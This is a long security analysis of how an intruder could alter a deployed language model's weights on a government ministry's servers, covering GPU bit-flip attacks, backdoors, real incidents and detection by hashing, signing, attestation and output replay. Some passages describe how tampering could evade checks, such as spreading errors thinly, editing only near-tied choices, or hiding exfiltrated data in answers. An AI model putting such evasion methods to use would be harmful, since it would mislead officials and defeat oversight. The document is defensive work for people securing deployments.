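Most inference servers keep model weights in graphics card memory, which is harder to attack than ordinary memory because its layout is undocumented, each access takes longer, and the card refreshes the stored charges more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) overcame these obstacles on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory.

The flips reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that a single flip in a weight's exponent could cause a massive loss of accuracy. The flips were made in real hardware, but they damaged the model generally, which the ministry's staff would soon notice.

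In 2026, two teams independently used such flips in a graphics card's memory for a more powerful attack than changing a model's weights. They gained read and write access to all of the host's main memory, and with it complete control of the machine. Schneier reports that these attacks, on two cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, also work only when the IOMMU is off.

This matters to the ministry because an attacker who controls the machine no longer has to flip the right bits in the model. They can edit the weights in memory directly and make as many changes as they like. Tanveer's marker-word backdoor changed 6,092 weights, which is far too many to change reliably with Rowhammer but easy with ordinary write access. The attacker could also insert the network that Qi and colleagues tested.

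### Error correction

After the 2025 attack, Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction, The Hacker News reports. The memory then stores extra bits alongside the data, which the hardware uses to find and repair errors. The usual design can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a different single error, in which case the hardware makes the wrong repair and passes on false data without warning.

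In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers defeated this protection with an attack called GPUThor. On four Ampere workstation cards with error correction on, a program with no special permissions could take full control of the machine, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, and the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November. A ministry that runs these cards should apply Nvidia's advice before then.

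GPUThor accesses memory 6.6 times as intensively as earlier attacks on graphics cards. CyberInsider reports that it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, depending on the card. At the highest rate, about one bit in 21,000 flipped. Earlier attacks produced a few hundred flips at most, according to Kaspersky.

Error correction still made undetected changes rare. The researchers recorded 387 double errors, which the hardware detected but could not repair, and only two triple errors that it repaired wrongly. A graphics card normally reports an error it cannot repair and stops the affected program, so an attacker trying to alter the ministry's weights this way would probably crash the server many times before making one undetected change. Taking over the machine first and then altering the weights looks much more practical.

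All four cards that GPUThor defeated were workstation models. Success on an Ampere workstation card does not show that the attack would work on Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips, which have error correction on by default. Nvidia says the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings. A ministry that runs a small model on workstation cards to save money may therefore be more exposed than one with data-centre hardware.

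### From broken models to chosen answers

Breaking a model takes far less precision than making it give a particular false answer. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, for example, describes bit flips that trap a model in endless repetition. The attack targets models built from many specialised parts, called experts, and flips bits in the router that decides which experts handle each piece of text. An attacker could use this method to disrupt the ministry's service but not to mislead officials.

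Other studies aim for more control. *Invisible Hands* (2025) tries to steer language models without knowing their exact weights or training data. It cites *PrisonBreak* (2024), which used fewer than 25 targeted bit flips to remove a model's safeguards. Like other attacks on refusals, removing safeguards would not make the model give officials false advice.

*TFL* (2026) comes closer to what an attacker would need for that, because it looks for bit flips that change a language model's output on chosen inputs. The researchers allowed at most 50 flips and, in their main tests, confined them to the last layer. Each row of weights there produces the score for one possible next word or part of a word, so changing a row mainly makes one word more or less likely. This gives the attacker finer control than a flip in an early layer, which could affect every later layer.

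A researcher can choose these flips in software by changing bits in a copy of the model and measuring the result. Software can change any bit, but in real memory only some cells are vulnerable, and each usually flips in only one direction. *TFL* reports 5,490,033 vulnerable bits in a test machine's memory, of which about half could flip from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0.

Even with that many vulnerable bits, the attacker needs particular ones. Operating systems usually divide memory into pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If the vulnerable bits are evenly spread, only about 84 pages in the whole machine have a bit at any given position that can flip in the required direction. The attacker has to get the right part of the model into one of those pages, then do the same for every other flip. Researchers can arrange this on a test machine, but a busy server's memory is much harder to predict.

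*TFL* also profiled ordinary main memory, not the graphics memory where the ministry's server would normally keep its weights. *GPUHammer* flipped bits in graphics memory, but reported a loss of accuracy, not a false answer chosen by the attacker. Together, the two results make a targeted attack on a graphics card plausible, but neither demonstrates one.

Unintended bit flips are also a problem for the attacker. If stray flips are evenly spread, about one in 16 will hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. This bit is 0 in nearly all weights, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A dozen stray flips in the ministry's model would more often than not hit at least one such bit. The model might survive because some weights matter little, but the attacker could not count on that.

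An attacker who prepared the model before its release, as in the single-bit attack on image-recognition models, would need much less luck. That attacker does the difficult work in advance and then only has to flip one known bit in the victim's copy.

### Who could attack the ministry's server this way?

The attacks on graphics cards all begin with a program running on the victim's machine. Most of the ministry's 2,000 staff could not carry them out, because they can only send questions to its chat service. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* describes similar limits for OneFlip, which needs only one bit flip. The attacker must have direct access to the model and run the attack from the same physical machine.

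GPUHammer identifies cloud providers as most at risk, because several customers may use the same graphics card at once. Home and office users face less danger. If the ministry rents part of a card, another customer could in principle attack its model without ever entering the ministry's network. Renting whole machines would largely remove this risk. If the ministry owns its servers, the likelier attacker is someone who can already run programs on them, such as a contractor whose fine-tuning jobs share a machine with the inference server. Running those jobs on separate machines would prevent this.

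### What happens when the server restarts?

A change that exists only in memory disappears when the server reloads the model from a clean file. Suppose the ministry restarts its server once a month and staff send 40,000 prompts per working day. An attacker who changes the weights just after a restart could affect up to 800,000 prompts over 20 working days. Nightly restarts would lower the limit to 40,000. If the ministry splits the prompts among four servers, changing one would affect only about a quarter of them, and staff might notice that the same question gets different answers.

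An attacker who keeps access can make the change again. A bootkit on the DPU is not stored on the host's disk, so restarting the server or reinstalling its operating system would not remove it. Eclypsium's attack takes less than a minute to repeat. Rowhammer is harder to repeat because the server may load the weights into different parts of memory each time. The attacker would then have to find the right positions again and risk more stray bit flips.

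Regular restarts are therefore an easy way to limit how long a one-off change lasts. To remove an attacker who can repeat the change, the ministry would also have to check the server's software libraries and reinstall trusted firmware on its DPUs and BMCs.

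## What does altering the model add for an intruder who is already inside?

In many break-ins, altering the model adds nothing, because an intruder who can overwrite the weights on the ministry's inference server usually has easier ways to steal information or mislead staff. Altering the model is worth the trouble only if it achieves something that a simpler change with the same access would not.

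### What an intruder can do without touching the model

The inference server handles every question and document that staff submit as readable text, so a small program running there can copy all of it. The server may also store passwords or access keys for the ministry's other systems. Intruders have stolen data in these ways for decades.

An intruder who wants to mislead officials also has simple options. A model's reply passes through the serving program and the chat application before a civil servant sees it, and a short program at either point could swap one figure or web address for another. Some organisations also use a router, which passes requests from an application to one or more models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router holds the full text of each exchange while it handles the request. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*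 (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in real use that could steal secrets or alter a model's requests to use tools, without any change to the model itself.

An intruder who rewrites answers in transit can make exact changes but can't easily adapt them to different questions and answers. Officials can phrase a question about widows' pensions in hundreds of ways, and changing one figure in an answer may make it contradict the next sentence. To get a fluent false answer, the intruder can instead add a hidden instruction to the prompt. In the chat-template experiments, such an instruction made most triggered answers wrong without any training, whereas Tanveer's direct edits to weights often failed to produce even a single marker word.

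| Way to mislead staff | What the intruder has to prepare | Main weakness | What an investigator could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite answers in transit | A short program and a list of replacements | It handles only wording that the intruder expected | The program, and a mismatch between the answer the model produced and the one staff saw |
| Add a hidden instruction | A sentence or two of text | The model may not follow it | The instruction, in plain language |
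| Alter the weights | A changed model whose other answers are still sound | The change may fail or damage the model | A file with the wrong hash, but no readable instruction |

The lack of a readable instruction matters most to an intruder who expects the ministry to search its servers.

### When the aim is to influence decisions

An intruder with full control of the server has little reason to edit the model's weights, even if the goal is to make officials refuse certain claims or favour a certain supplier, which theft would not help with. The intruder can mislead officials just as well by rewriting the model's answers or giving it hidden instructions.

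The objection is much weaker when the intruder has narrower access. A contractor who runs the fine-tuning may be able to save a new model but have no account on the chat application and no view of staff questions. The contractor cannot rewrite answers in transit, so changing the model may be the only way to influence them. Access is also narrow when a ministry sensibly lets one account install models and others run the server, because anyone who steals the installer's password can change the model and not much else.

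Suppose a company's 300 developers all use a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run software, and the agent depends on the company's own inference server. Altering the model helps an intruder who has reached only that server, because they cannot open the code but can influence what the agent writes. An intruder on a developer's computer has no use for the model, since editing the code directly is quicker.

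### When the effect has to outlast the break-in

Suppose the ministry discovers the intruder, changes every password and reinstalls the server's operating system. Retraining the model would take days, so the technicians copy the tuned version back from shared storage. If the intruder altered that version, the technicians have reinstalled the flaw along with it.

Ordinary malware can also survive a clean-up, but technicians know where to look for it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes intruders who kept their hold on AI servers with disguised system services, their own login keys, and a scheduled task that downloaded the malware again every 15 minutes. These are familiar methods, and 28 of 65 security products recognised the intruders' cryptocurrency-mining program. A virus scanner has no comparable way to recognise a false pension rule among a model's billions of weights.

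This advantage disappears if the ministry assumes an intruder may have changed its model, restores the weights, adapters and templates from a copy the intruder could not reach, and checks their hashes. RAND's protections for deployed weights include version monitoring, encryption and access controls. Encryption protects a stored file from someone who reaches only the disk, but it gives little protection against an intruder who controls the inference server, because that server needs the key to load the model.

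Leaving a backdoor behind also has disadvantages for the intruder. Without access, they cannot fix a trigger that never fires, check whether officials believed the answers, or remove the evidence. They have to get everything right in advance, as someone who poisons a public release does. The backdoor also stops having an effect when the ministry moves to a new model, which may happen within a year.

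An altered coding agent can cause damage that outlasts the model. If it adds one exploitable flaw a week to the company's software for three months, about 13 flaws will remain after the company installs a clean copy, and developers would have to find and fix each one separately. However, the same flaws would remain if the intruder had instead changed the code the agent wrote while it was in transit, so lasting damage is not an advantage specific to editing weights.

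### When other systems act on the output

A model's output can reach systems that the intruder cannot. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* calls a coding agent the sharpest case, because its tools run on the developer's own machine and can install packages or run commands. Any tool request the agent executes runs with the developer's permissions. An intruder who alters the model on the company's inference server could therefore act on 300 computers without a password for any of them.

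The ministry's assistant gives an intruder less reach, as long as an official reads each answer and decides what to do.

Rewriting answers in transit gives an intruder the same reach as altering the model, unless the organisation protects the path between the model and its users. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes sealing routers inside hardware that can prove which software it runs. An intruder could no longer change the agent's requests at a sealed router, but an altered model further back would still produce harmful requests, and the router would deliver them unchanged. Protecting the path therefore makes the model a more attractive target, though the organisation can counter this by also checking the model's hash.

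Copying also spreads an altered model to machines the intruder has never entered. Suppose the ministry tunes its model once and sends the result to servers in seven regional offices. Someone who alters the central copy before distribution reaches all seven. To do the same by rewriting answers in transit, they would have to break into each office's server or a component that all the offices share. Altering the weights therefore extends the intruder's reach for the same reason that poisoning a public release does, but only within one organisation.

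### When errors have to look ordinary

Staff know that language models make mistakes, so if the assistant gives a widow's pension as €940 a month when the rule says €1,040, an official will probably blame the model and check the figure next time. If the same wrong number appeared in an official database, staff would be more likely to ask who had changed it.

The text looks equally unsuspicious whether the intruder altered the weights or rewrote the answer in transit, but the two methods differ when someone investigates. A technician might load the ministry's model on a test machine and ask the question again. If a program on the main server had changed the answer, the test machine would give the correct one, and the technician would know that something was wrong with the server. If the intruder had altered the stored weights, both machines would give the wrong answer, and the technician might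 conclude that the fine-tuning had gone badly.

A small increase in errors is also hard to detect. In an invented example, an assistant normally gets 3% of pension questions wrong, and a backdoor raises this to 3.5%. Reviewers would have to check about 9,500 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from luck. But if all the extra errors concern one benefit that accounts for 1% of questions, half the answers about that benefit are now wrong, and a specialist might notice within a day. To pass as ordinary mistakes, the errors must be rare even among the cases the intruder wants to affect, which limits how many decisions the intruder can influence.

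An altered coding agent has to get past more checks. Developers review the code it writes, test it and often scan it for known flaws. A request to download a strange program would stand out, but a missing check on a user's input could pass for an ordinary bug. The company also keeps every version of its code, so an investigator can look for a pattern months later, whereas the ministry may delete its chat records after a few weeks, leaving only the officials' decisions.

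### What intruders have done with AI servers

Intruders in AI systems have so far mostly stolen computing power and credentials. The largest documented example is ShadowRay, a series of attacks on Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray let users submit jobs without logging in, so anyone who could reach its control page could run programs on the machines behind it. Its maker, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw, because it intended Ray only for closed networks.

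Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reports hundreds of compromised clusters and evidence of attacks from September 2023. The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole password hashes and opened connections that let them run further commands. Oligo also found access keys for company accounts on Hugging Face. An intruder could have used these keys to replace a company's published models, turning a break-in at one organisation into a poisoned public release.

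Attackers could have altered the weights on these clusters, but Oligo does not show that anyone did. It says an attacker "could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy", and could potentially modify users' requests or the responses. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists tampering with models among the attackers' actions. That entry summarises a press report, so Oligo's more cautious wording is better evidence. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques the attackers used, none of which alters a model, though it relies on Oligo for all ten.

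In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo found a different group using the same weakness. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. On some compromised machines, the group could reach files containing a company's own model weights. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that the group could have stolen these files but do not report any changes to them. The group mined cryptocurrency, took database passwords and used some of the machines to attack websites. A listing for a June 2026 talk at a conference of OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes the campaign as still active and growing.

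An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on a stolen machine has good reason to leave its models alone. The mining makes money as long as the owner suspects nothing, and strange answers from a model might prompt an investigation. These intruders even left part of each machine's capacity unused to avoid attention.

Thieves who resell access to models have a similar interest. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' stolen credentials to enter accounts for hosted AI services. They then "altered the capabilities of these services" and sold access to others, who produced content including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft describes tools for getting past the services' safeguards but does not mention any change to weights. The weights were probably untouched, since a customer account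 on a hosted service would not normally allow changes to them.

Other groups use models that organisations run themselves. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced a business that searched the internet for unprotected model servers, tested them and sold access at discounts of 40% to 60%. The researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Both work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

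Some buyers and thieves want the model so they can use it in further attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that three operators used the lab's decoy servers to run hacking tools or assist with similar work between March and May 2026. Sysdig observed an attacker doing the same in June.

None of these three security companies reports that intruders changed a model's weights. Intruders could have altered the models on some of the servers through Ollama's open management interface, which *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) also describes. But someone who sells access to a model, or uses it to run a hacking tool, needs it to work properly.

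### What visitors to an open model server tried to change

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy servers that imitated Ollama for 84 days and recorded what strangers did when a server appeared to let them change its models. The decoys logged every request, but they had no model behind them, so no weights could change.

Of 290,887 requests, about 79% only asked for information about the software or its models. Another 3,832 asked the server to download a model, and most of those looked like tests of whether the download would work. In 501 cases, the visitor requested a model that someone had already altered to remove its refusals. People who wanted a less restricted model could therefore use a public one instead of editing the model on the server.

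Only 121 requests, about one in 2,400, were attempts to create a new model, which in Ollama can mean giving an existing one new instructions. In 29 of them, the visitor reused the name of a well-known model, either to test the server's controls or to make users trust the copy. Elzer and colleagues also found 27 requests containing a message that told the victim about a security hole and asked for a Bitcoin donation. The senders wanted to change what users saw, but they used readable text and made no attempt to hide it.

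These results describe people who scan the internet for any open server. An anonymous decoy would be unlikely to attract someone who wanted to mislead officials or influence their decisions, because no officials use it. The study therefore supports the objection when the intruder is an opportunistic criminal, but it provides little evidence about one who has chosen to target the ministry.

### What insiders have done

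Insiders have shown more interest in the models themselves. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused a former intern of sabotaging AI model training. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* reports that the company acknowledged the incident in a statement on its news service Toutiao.

TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance sought 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, in damages from a former intern, alleging that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024. According to Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance told employees in a notice that he had acted out of anger over how the team shared its resources and had used those resources up. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that he did not immediately respond to emailed questions, so the public account is largely ByteDance's.

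If the allegations are true, the tampering probably affected the weights the project was training, since the training code determines them. ByteDance said its official projects and other business were unaffected, which suggests that no deployed model changed. The alleged aim was also to spoil a colleague's work, and making a finished model quietly mislead its users would have required much more care. The case shows that someone with ordinary access to training jobs may be willing to misuse it.

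The 2025 changes to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, came closer to influencing what people believe. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

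Grok then began to discuss claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

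According to xAI, someone changed the text that Grok receives before each user's message and left the weights untouched. The change required no training run and immediately affected a public service, which strongly supports the objection. But its effect was far too broad to last. It might have gone unnoticed for longer if the instruction had applied only to certain questions.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review changes. Publishing weights would not allow the same review, because nobody can find a political instruction by reading them. An insider who expects colleagues to check every prompt therefore has more reason to consider altering the model.

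### Would the public know if a state had done it?

None of these accounts establishes that anyone altered a deployed model's weights, and none names a state as the culprit. Kaplan searched for state-supplied backdoors and found none, but that search concerned models before release, not break-ins at a victim's premises.

Public cases are a poor guide to what states do, because the most visible attackers are the easiest to find. Oligo identified the ShadowRay intruders from their mining programs and the lists of jobs they had submitted. The lists are some evidence that most of the intruders did not edit models, because an edit submitted as a job would have appeared there. But the lists would not normally include commands that intruders typed over their own connections. Checking for edits made that way would have meant comparing each organisation's weights with a clean copy, which Oligo does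 not report doing.

A lack of public cases is strong evidence that alterations are rare only if each one is likely to become public. Suppose states had altered 20 deployed models, and each alteration had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public knew of none would be 36%. If each had a 50% chance, that figure would fall to about one in a million. The true chance is unknown, but several things lower it. A state would choose few victims and try to keep the model working normally, and a ministry that discovered the change might keep it secret. A ministry willing to speak would still have to show who made the change, which it probably couldn't do from the weights alone.

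The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals do not commonly alter weights to make money, but it is weak evidence about a patient intruder who wants to influence one government. Better evidence would come from organisations that check their models after a break-in and publish the result even when they find nothing, as Hugging Face did for its public models after the July 2026 attack.

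## Can the victim tell that its model has been altered?

Suppose the ministry runs an unmodified public model and an intruder edits a few thousand of its weights. The ministry can detect the change by comparing its file's hash with that of the published original. If the developer had made the same edit before publication, the hashes would match and the developer's signature would be valid, because the poisoned file would be the published original.

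This asymmetry is the main disadvantage of the local route for an attacker, but it lasts only while the ministry has a clean original to compare with. Once the ministry fine-tunes the model, no outsider has a copy of the result, so the ministry has to rely on its own records.

### Comparing hashes

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a standard hash function such as SHA-256, so a match shows that the file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier.

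Hashing is fast enough to repeat often. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) took up to 26 seconds to hash their 8.6 GB copy of GPT2-XL on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a 16 GB model would take about 50 seconds. Hashing the weights on the graphics card instead made the check up to 269 times as fast. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to compute, the gain on the same card was at most about 30 times.

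A ministry that restarts its server every night can easily spare 50 seconds for the check. A faster check matters more to a company that loads different models all day and might otherwise skip it.

The ministry also has to protect its list of approved hashes, because an intruder who can edit both the list and the model can make them match. For a public model, the ministry can look up the hash again on the hub or ask another organisation that downloaded the same version, but it has no such outside source for its own model.

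### When the ministry holds the only reference copy

After fine-tuning, the ministry can hash the new model and store the hash where the server's administrators cannot change it. From then on, comparing hashes works as well as it did for the public model, but it cannot detect tampering that happened before the ministry took the first hash.

If a contractor poisons the training data or replaces the finished weights during that period, the ministry will record the altered model's hash as the approved one, and every later comparison will match. An attacker who gets in early enough therefore avoids detection by hash, as does someone who poisons a public release.

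The ministry could repeat the fine-tuning from a clean public model, but it should not expect the same hash, because small differences in how machines round numbers can give two untampered runs slightly different weights. A second run could still reveal a large difference in behaviour, though the ministry would have to train the model twice.

With an adapter, the main weights stay identical to the public release, so the ministry can still check them against the public hash. Only the adapter lacks an outside reference, and a 35 MB file is much easier to store, inspect and replace than a 16 GB one.

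Compression can also break the link to a trusted original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that developers sign their full-precision weights, but many users run a compressed file that somebody else made from them. That person can sign the compressed file, but the signature does not show that it was made faithfully from the developer's weights. To verify that, a user would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

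Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its publisher made the files for an outsider to repeat the process under the researchers' rules. By comparison, independent testers can reproduce more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a Linux operating system.

The cause was mostly poor record-keeping. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor. The eighth had been made with an older version of the software.

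When the match isn't exact, a user has to decide whether a small difference came from tampering. Compressing a model on different machines can change enough weights to hide tampering with up to about 0.2% of them, if the attacker spreads minimal changes evenly. That limit rises with a wider range of machines. Liu and Tsai could catch some sparse edits by looking for unusually large individual changes, but their statistical tests missed a targeted edit to the table that represents the model's vocabulary.

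The ministry can avoid this uncertainty by compressing its own tuned model. When Liu and Tsai repeated the compression with the same program on the same machine, they got an identical file in all 16 configurations they tried. If the ministry records its settings and keeps a clean full-precision copy, it can recreate the compressed file whenever it suspects tampering and compare the hashes.

### What a signature adds

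The signer uses a private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An intruder can replace a model and an unsigned hash list on the same disk, but cannot produce a valid new signature without the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model package and signs the whole list. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. This matters to the ministry because an intruder can change its model's answers through a chat template without changing the weights.

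The signing format works with an organisation's own keys, so the ministry can sign its tuned model without publishing it. NVIDIA says it has used the format for all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it also worked with Google's Kaggle hub on signing models automatically during upload. Maruseac, who works at Google, recommends signing a model after training and verifying it at every use.

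Microsoft and NVIDIA give similar advice in their joint guidance of October 2026. According to Help Net Security, they tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should confirm that a file matches the published one before testing what it does. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. This is sensible advice for a downloaded model, but when the ministry tunes a model, it becomes the publisher and has to create the evidence it would otherwise expect from the developer.

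A valid signature does not prove that the server is running the right model. A contractor who controls the ministry's signing key can sign an altered model. The signature on a year-old version also remains valid, so the server must also check that it is running the intended version. The main difficulty is organisational, because the ministry has to keep the key away from both the people who train the model and those who run the server.

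*Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) extends signing to the steps in a model's history. One signed record could link the public model to the ministry's training data, and another could link the tuned model to its compressed version. If a record proves false, the ministry can stop trusting whoever signed it. The records would help an investigator find the step at which the model was altered, but they depend on each signer describing their own step honestly.

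### Checking the model as it loads

A victim that verifies its model every morning could still run an altered one if an intruder swapped the file at noon and restarted the server. Gan and Ghodsi close this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the graphics card's memory and checking the signature before use. Their method detects tampering on the user's own storage, on the hub, or during download. They assume that the machine doing the check is secure, since an intruder who controls it could make it accept any weights.

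Attestation addresses that assumption. A separate machine compares the software measurements in the hardware's report with an approved list. NVIDIA describes an arrangement for confidential containers (encrypted environments for running programs) in which the server receives the model's decryption key only after its report passes. A server with unauthorised software therefore cannot load the model.

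This check confirms that approved software loaded the model, and it can also cover the model's files if the ministry includes their hashes in the measurements. It does not confirm that the approved software is free of flaws or that the approved model is free of backdoors. The ministry also has to update its approved list every time it patches the server, and the check loses much of its value if staff approve new measurements without finding out why they changed.

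Attestation can also let someone outside the ministry hold the reference copy. NVIDIA proposes a design for running closed models on a customer's own machines in which the developer alone controls the weights and the customer controls the data. Both can verify that the model runs in the approved environment. The ministry's administrators could not simply edit the weights under this design, but the ministry would have to trust the developer and could no longer inspect the model itself.

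Confidential computing can block many later changes to the weights in memory, though not those made by code inside the serving program. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Irregular, sets out principles for such systems, with the stated aim of keeping users' data and the model's weights confidential. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends the technology for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, again mainly to prevent theft.

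A less demanding but partial measure is to hash the weights in memory again while the server is running. In a separate essay, Banerjee recommends checking deployed weights against a reference hash regularly. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, so repeated checks look practical, but they did not test this use, and their threat model excludes changes made after loading. An intruder could also restore the correct weights just before each check or falsify its result.

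### Replaying requests on a trusted server

The ministry could instead record a sample of questions and answers, send the same questions to a second server that holds a clean copy of the model, and see whether the answers agree. This can reveal a change anywhere between the user's question and the reply, including one in memory, even if the ministry does not know how the intruder made it.

Language models complicate the comparison because they choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) deal with this by recording the seed, the number from which a server generates its random choices. A trusted server given the same model, text and seed should produce almost exactly the same tokens (words or parts of words).

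One common method takes the model's score for each possible token, adds an offset generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. In this invented example, the clean model is about to state the amount of a widow's pension, and each figure is a single token.

| Token | Probability | Score (natural log of the probability) | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 90% | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
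| 940 | 1% | −4.6 | 0.3 | −4.3 |

The trusted server picks 1,040 by a margin of 4.7. If the main server answers 940, rounding differences are very unlikely to be the cause. But if "may" and "can" had totals of 0.201 and 0.200, a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. A mismatch is much more suspicious when the margin is wide.

The trusted server can check every token choice in the recorded answer in one pass, instead of writing the answer again one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues say this typically allows 3 to 10 times the throughput of writing. They also run the checks on separate hardware and software so that they don't slow the main service.

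#### A method designed to catch thieves

Rinberg and colleagues wanted to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. Someone who controls the inference server can hide data in the answers without changing the weights on the server, by choosing between plausible words in a pattern that encodes the data. An accomplice outside then collects the answers and decodes the data.

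On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of their four models, the check reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. This result does not set a limit on tampering, because someone who wants to deny one pension may need to change only one answer, while a thief needs an enormous number of them.

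Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often the outputs of honest servers differ on replay. Across four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed. Because each answer contains many tokens, 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm for every mismatch would be useless at the ministry because honest servers would set it off too often.

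They therefore gave more weight to wide margins and combined the evidence from successive answers. Their monitor starts with an evidence value of 1, increases it when suspicious mismatches are more common than in honest traffic, and raises an alarm when the value reaches 200. They set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% or less, however long it runs, provided that the ministry's later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

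When the thief did not know the seed, the monitor detected all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. When the thief knew the seed and hid data only at near-ties, the monitor detected the highest rate of theft tested in every stream on two models, in 1.7% of streams on a third, and in none on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

#### How far the results apply to tampering

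Some tampering should be easier to detect than this kind of theft. A thief can choose words that are almost as likely as the clean model's own output, but an intruder who wants a false pension figure usually has to make the server give an answer that is much less likely under the clean model. Rinberg and colleagues also expect their system to flag manipulated outputs and software faults, because it checks for any departure from the model's normal calculations.

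There is evidence that replay can also detect changed weights. A related method, Token-DiFR, could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But compression slightly changes nearly every calculation, while a well-made backdoor changes almost nothing until the trigger appears. To see the difference, the ministry has to replay a request that triggered the backdoor.

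If the victim replays a random 1% of requests, it takes 69 triggered answers to give it an even chance of checking at least one. At 10%, it takes seven. Replaying every request avoids this delay but requires more computing and a complete record of staff questions, which would itself be a target for spies.

The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built is also poorly suited to rare triggers. It detects a sustained rise in suspicious answers, which a thief causes by hiding data in a large share of the traffic. If ordinary rounding produces a suspicious mismatch in 5% of answers and a backdoor affects one answer in 5,000, the rate rises only to about 5.02%, a change the monitor would probably never detect.

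The ministry could examine individual answers instead, but it would get many false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a version of the earlier method that raised an alarm at the first highly suspicious token, and it raised false alarms in at least 98% of 250-answer streams from an unaltered model. At 40,000 prompts a day, the ministry would get roughly 160 alarms or more, and someone would have to check whether each pair of answers differed in substance or only in wording.

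An intruder who accepts a smaller effect could also copy the careful thief by changing only choices that are nearly tied. If the clean model is almost evenly split between two suppliers, the altered model could always recommend the same one, and each choice would look like a near-tie. The intruder could not make the model recommend a supplier it would normally reject, but a slight preference repeated over hundreds of contracts could still be valuable. No study has tested replay against this kind of tampering.

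Replay also works only if the trusted server's copy is clean. If both servers load the same altered file, or if the public release was already poisoned, their answers will agree. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for theft, because their method cannot stop a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights. To catch a changed chat template, the ministry has to replay the user's original message through an approved template, not the prompt that the main server produced.

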